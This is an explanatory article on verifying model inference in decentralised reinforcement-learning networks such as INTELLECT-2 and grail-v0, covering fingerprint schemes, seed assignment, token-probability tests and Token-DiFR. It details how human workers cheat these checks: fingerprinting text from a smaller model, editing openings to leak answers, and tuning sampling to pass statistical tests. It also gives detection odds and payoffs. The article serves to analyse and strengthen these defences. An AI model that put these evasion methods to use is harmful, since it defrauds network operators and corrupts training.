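Checking is faster than generating because a model has to write one token at a time but can read a finished text all at once. Jaghouar and colleagues put the speedup at up to 100 times, while Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put it at three to five times. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how much computing checking takes, since it compares how many tokens a server can process, and a busy server generates many texts at once. Validators in INTELLECT-2 also checked only random samples, and typically finished within a minute.

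In Prime Intellect's own tests, TOPLOC caught every changed model, prompt and precision setting with no false positives. Karvonen and colleagues found its fixed threshold too coarse to detect small deviations such as compression. In their tests, a detector needed 0.56 bytes of fingerprint data per token to recognise almost perfectly that Qwen3-30B-A3B was running with compressed working memory when the worker and the validator had the same type of GPU. It needed 32 bytes, four times what TOPLOC normally sends, when the types differed.

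### Assigned tasks and current versions

TOPLOC doesn't stop a worker from running the right model on easy tasks. INTELLECT-2 therefore assigned the tasks through a random seed:

$$\text{seed} = \text{worker's address} \times \text{step} + \text{submissions so far in this step}$$

A worker with address 7 would use seed 84 for its first submission in step 12 and seed 85 for its second. The validator recalculates the seed and checks that the worker attempted the right tasks. A worker can't skip a hard batch, because the seed changes only after a submission. But it can calculate its seeds for later steps and prepare answers in advance, because the seed formula uses no secret values.

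The seed also prevents most replays. Rollouts from step 11 answer the wrong tasks for step 12, and a second copy of a file answers the wrong tasks for the next submission. The fingerprint adds some protection because it comes from a particular version of the model. But consecutive versions differ little, so a tolerance wide enough for hardware differences may also let through rollouts from the previous version. This probably does little harm. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rollouts up to four steps old, it learned as well as with fresh ones.

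Long answers take more compute to generate, so a worker also gains by cutting them short. INTELLECT-2's validators required each rollout to reach the maximum length or end with an end-of-text token that had a probability above 0.1. This rule can reject honest work, because a model sometimes stops at a point where stopping was unlikely. If it has a 5% chance of stopping at each of three points, it will stop at one of them 14% of the time. The network slashed the stake of any worker whose file it rejected, even an honest one, and removed the worker from the run.

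### grail-v0, check by check

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a paid reinforcement learning network on Bittensor, built by the team behind Gauntlet. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in rounds of about six minutes. Validators sample some of the workers, rollouts and token positions, and run these checks:

1. The file has the right format, and its tokens belong to the model's vocabulary.
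2. The worker attempted the task it was assigned, and its reported reward matches the validator's own marking.
3. A fingerprint of the activations, the grail proof, matches.
4. The probabilities that the worker reports for its tokens match those of the correct model.
5. These probabilities are distributed as they should be for text the model wrote itself.
6. The rollout reaches the maximum length or ends with a plausible end-of-text token.

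The grail proof takes four bytes per token, half as much as TOPLOC. The worker takes the 32 largest activations and rounds each to one of 31 levels, from −15 to 15. It then multiplies each level by a random number between −127 and 127 and adds up the results. For example, with just three activations at levels 12, −7 and 9 and random numbers 5, −20 and 3, the sum is 60 + 140 + 27 = 227. If the validator gets level 8 instead of 9 for the last activation, its sum is 224. The difference of 3 is well within the tolerance, which starts at 50 and grows for later tokens.

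Guessing isn't a realistic threat. Templar Research calculates that a guess has a 0.16% chance of passing at one position, and that guessing all 16 positions the validator checks is as hard as breaking a 148-bit key. That assumes all sums are equally likely, but they cluster around zero, so a forger that always sends zero would pass at least 1.3% of the time at each position. The odds of passing at all 16 would still be around one in $10^{30}$.

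A worker that fails the grail proof is banned for 20 rounds, about two hours. But validators check rollouts one round late, while the trainer is already using them, so a false rollout can affect one round of training. Templar Research reports that this didn't destabilise learning. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 12.7% to 47.6%, about as high as in a conventional run.

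The network pays each worker in proportion to the fourth power of its share of valid rollouts. A worker that splits its output evenly among ten identities therefore earns a thousandth as much. This works better than squaring does in Gauntlet, because a worker with a tenth of the computing power produces about a tenth of the rollouts. But the same rule also rewards undetected cheating, so a worker that doubles its output this way raises its score 16-fold.

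### Text that the model read but didn't write

Templar Research met two abuses early on, and the grail proof caught neither:

- Some workers wrote the text with a smaller model, then ran the correct model over it once to get valid fingerprints.
- Others changed the first few tokens of an attempt to give away the answer. The model then had no need to reason, so the rollouts became much shorter.

The second abuse also affected what the model could learn. Workers produced three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer could use, and the trainer chose among them partly by reward per token, which favours short correct answers. An experiment in *Hail to the Thief* (2025) showed that withholding the answers from workers doesn't by itself prevent manipulated rollouts.

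Both abuses are possible because a fingerprint shows that the correct model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability". A worker could submit any text, including a solution copied from the web, and still produce a perfect fingerprint.

They also argue that the extra pass uses up the compute a cheat hoped to save, which is true of a slightly compressed model but not of a much smaller one. Suppose a rollout takes 1 unit of compute to generate honestly and 0.25 to process once it is finished. With a compressed copy that generates it for 0.8 units, the total is 1.05, so cheating takes more compute than honest work. With a small model that generates it for 0.1 units, the total is 0.35. The cheat can then produce almost three times as many rollouts on the same hardware, and under grail-v0's payment rule its score rises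 about 67-fold.

### Testing how the tokens were chosen

INTELLECT-2's validators looked for text from a smaller model by checking the probabilities that the correct model gives to the submitted tokens. For honest text, most of these probabilities are near 1. Text from a smaller model has a second peak near 0, because a small model often picks tokens that the correct model gives a very low probability.

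Templar Research tried several measures of the shape of the distribution of token probabilities, including one for double peaks, and found most too noisy or too dependent on the task. The 10th percentile worked best. In a 1,000-token rollout, this is roughly the probability of the 100th least likely token. Validators calculate it for the whole rollout to detect smaller models, and separately for the beginning to detect edited openings.

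This test sometimes flags honest rollouts, so validators ban a worker only if a large share of its sampled rollouts fail. Suppose the test flags 5% of honest rollouts and half of false ones, and a validator samples 20 rollouts and bans the worker if at least six fail. An honest worker would be banned about once in 3,000 rounds, or every 12 to 13 days. A worker that faked every rollout would be banned 98% of the time it was checked. One that faked a fifth of its rollouts would be banned in only 5% of checks, but if validators checked it every round and each ban lasted 20 rounds, it would still spend about half its time banned.

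A worker can also adjust its text to pass the check. Karvonen and colleagues tested a similar measure, the tokens' average negative log-probability. By changing how randomly a compressed model picked its tokens, they matched the correct model's average, and detection fell almost to chance. They didn't try this on the 10th percentile, but many different texts can match that too.

Templar Research wants to borrow ideas from *LOGIC* (Singh, Virga and colleagues, 2025). In that method, the worker reports the most likely tokens at each position with their probabilities. The validator recalculates them at ten random positions and compares the two sets with a statistical test, where the pass mark was 0.95. With a 3-billion-parameter model, honest workers scored above 0.999, a compressed copy about 0.15 and a 1-billion-parameter model about 0.006.

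Singh and colleagues' claim that LOGIC detects workers that generate with a smaller model holds if the workers report the smaller model's probabilities. But a worker can instead run the correct model over the finished text and report that model's probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues include LOGIC among the methods with this gap.

Their own test, Token-DiFR, closes most of the gap by fixing the randomness. A language model gives every possible next token a score. A common way to pick one is to add a random number to each score and take the highest total. If the worker and the validator use the same seed, they add the same random numbers:

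| Next token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| "then" | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| "but" | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An honest worker has to submit "then". If it submits "so", the validator records a gap of 0.6. Rounding differences between GPUs change the choice only when two totals are almost equal. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The validator averages the gaps over many tokens.

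Token-DiFR detected heavy compression (four bits per weight) almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Milder compression of the model's working memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. INTELLECT-2's main run set reasoning targets of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens per task, so a few rollouts would often be enough to detect either kind of compression. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, the test couldn't reliably detect the smallest deviations, such as a slightly higher temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens).

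The main experiments didn't include a much smaller model or edited openings. A smaller model should produce larger gaps than compression does. A handful of edited tokens could barely change an average over thousands, so a validator would also have to look for single large gaps, a method Karvonen and colleagues found useful against rare faults.

The coordinator must also assign the seed, or a worker could try many seeds until one gave a short answer. INTELLECT-2's formula could do this if it determined the tokens as well as the tasks. Every worker would then have to choose tokens in the same way, which would limit its freedom to optimise its software. That freedom matters in grail-v0, where the best worker produced more than 7,000 rollouts per round, while the standard program produced about 128 on one A100 GPU.

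*VeriLLM* (2025) describes a simpler comparison, in which validators predict the tokens from the recalculated activations and look for mismatches. This works when the model always picks its most likely token. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts at the same task, so the comparison would also require a shared seed.

Speculative decoding remains an open problem for both Templar Research and Karvonen and colleagues. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass and keeps those that fit. If the check is exact, the text is as good as the large model's own, so the trainer loses nothing. A worker can save more computation by accepting drafts too readily, and its text will still contain few of the very unlikely tokens that the 10th-percentile test is designed to detect.

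### Checks and attacks in 2026

The grail proof has since been used with larger models. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes its use with 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics and programming, to keep out rollouts from outdated or altered versions. Covenant AI ran grail as one of its three subnets before leaving Bittensor, according to BeInCrypto's *Bittensor’s TAO Leads Crypto Losers After Key Subnet Operator Departs*.

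Newer schemes check more than the last layer of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the worker commits to every intermediate result, and the validator asks to see a few random paths through them. This takes much less computation than a full cryptographic proof. *TensorCommitments* (2026) includes tests against tampering designed to barely change the largest last-layer activations, which TOPLOC and the grail proof record. Both schemes check that the model did the calculation, but neither alone shows that the model generated the tokens.

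The tolerance for hardware differences is itself a weakness. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model is split across several workers, one worker can disrupt the output with changes no larger than ordinary rounding differences. Bitwise reproducible software would remove the need for a tolerance, but every worker would have to run it, including those that now compete by writing faster software of their own.
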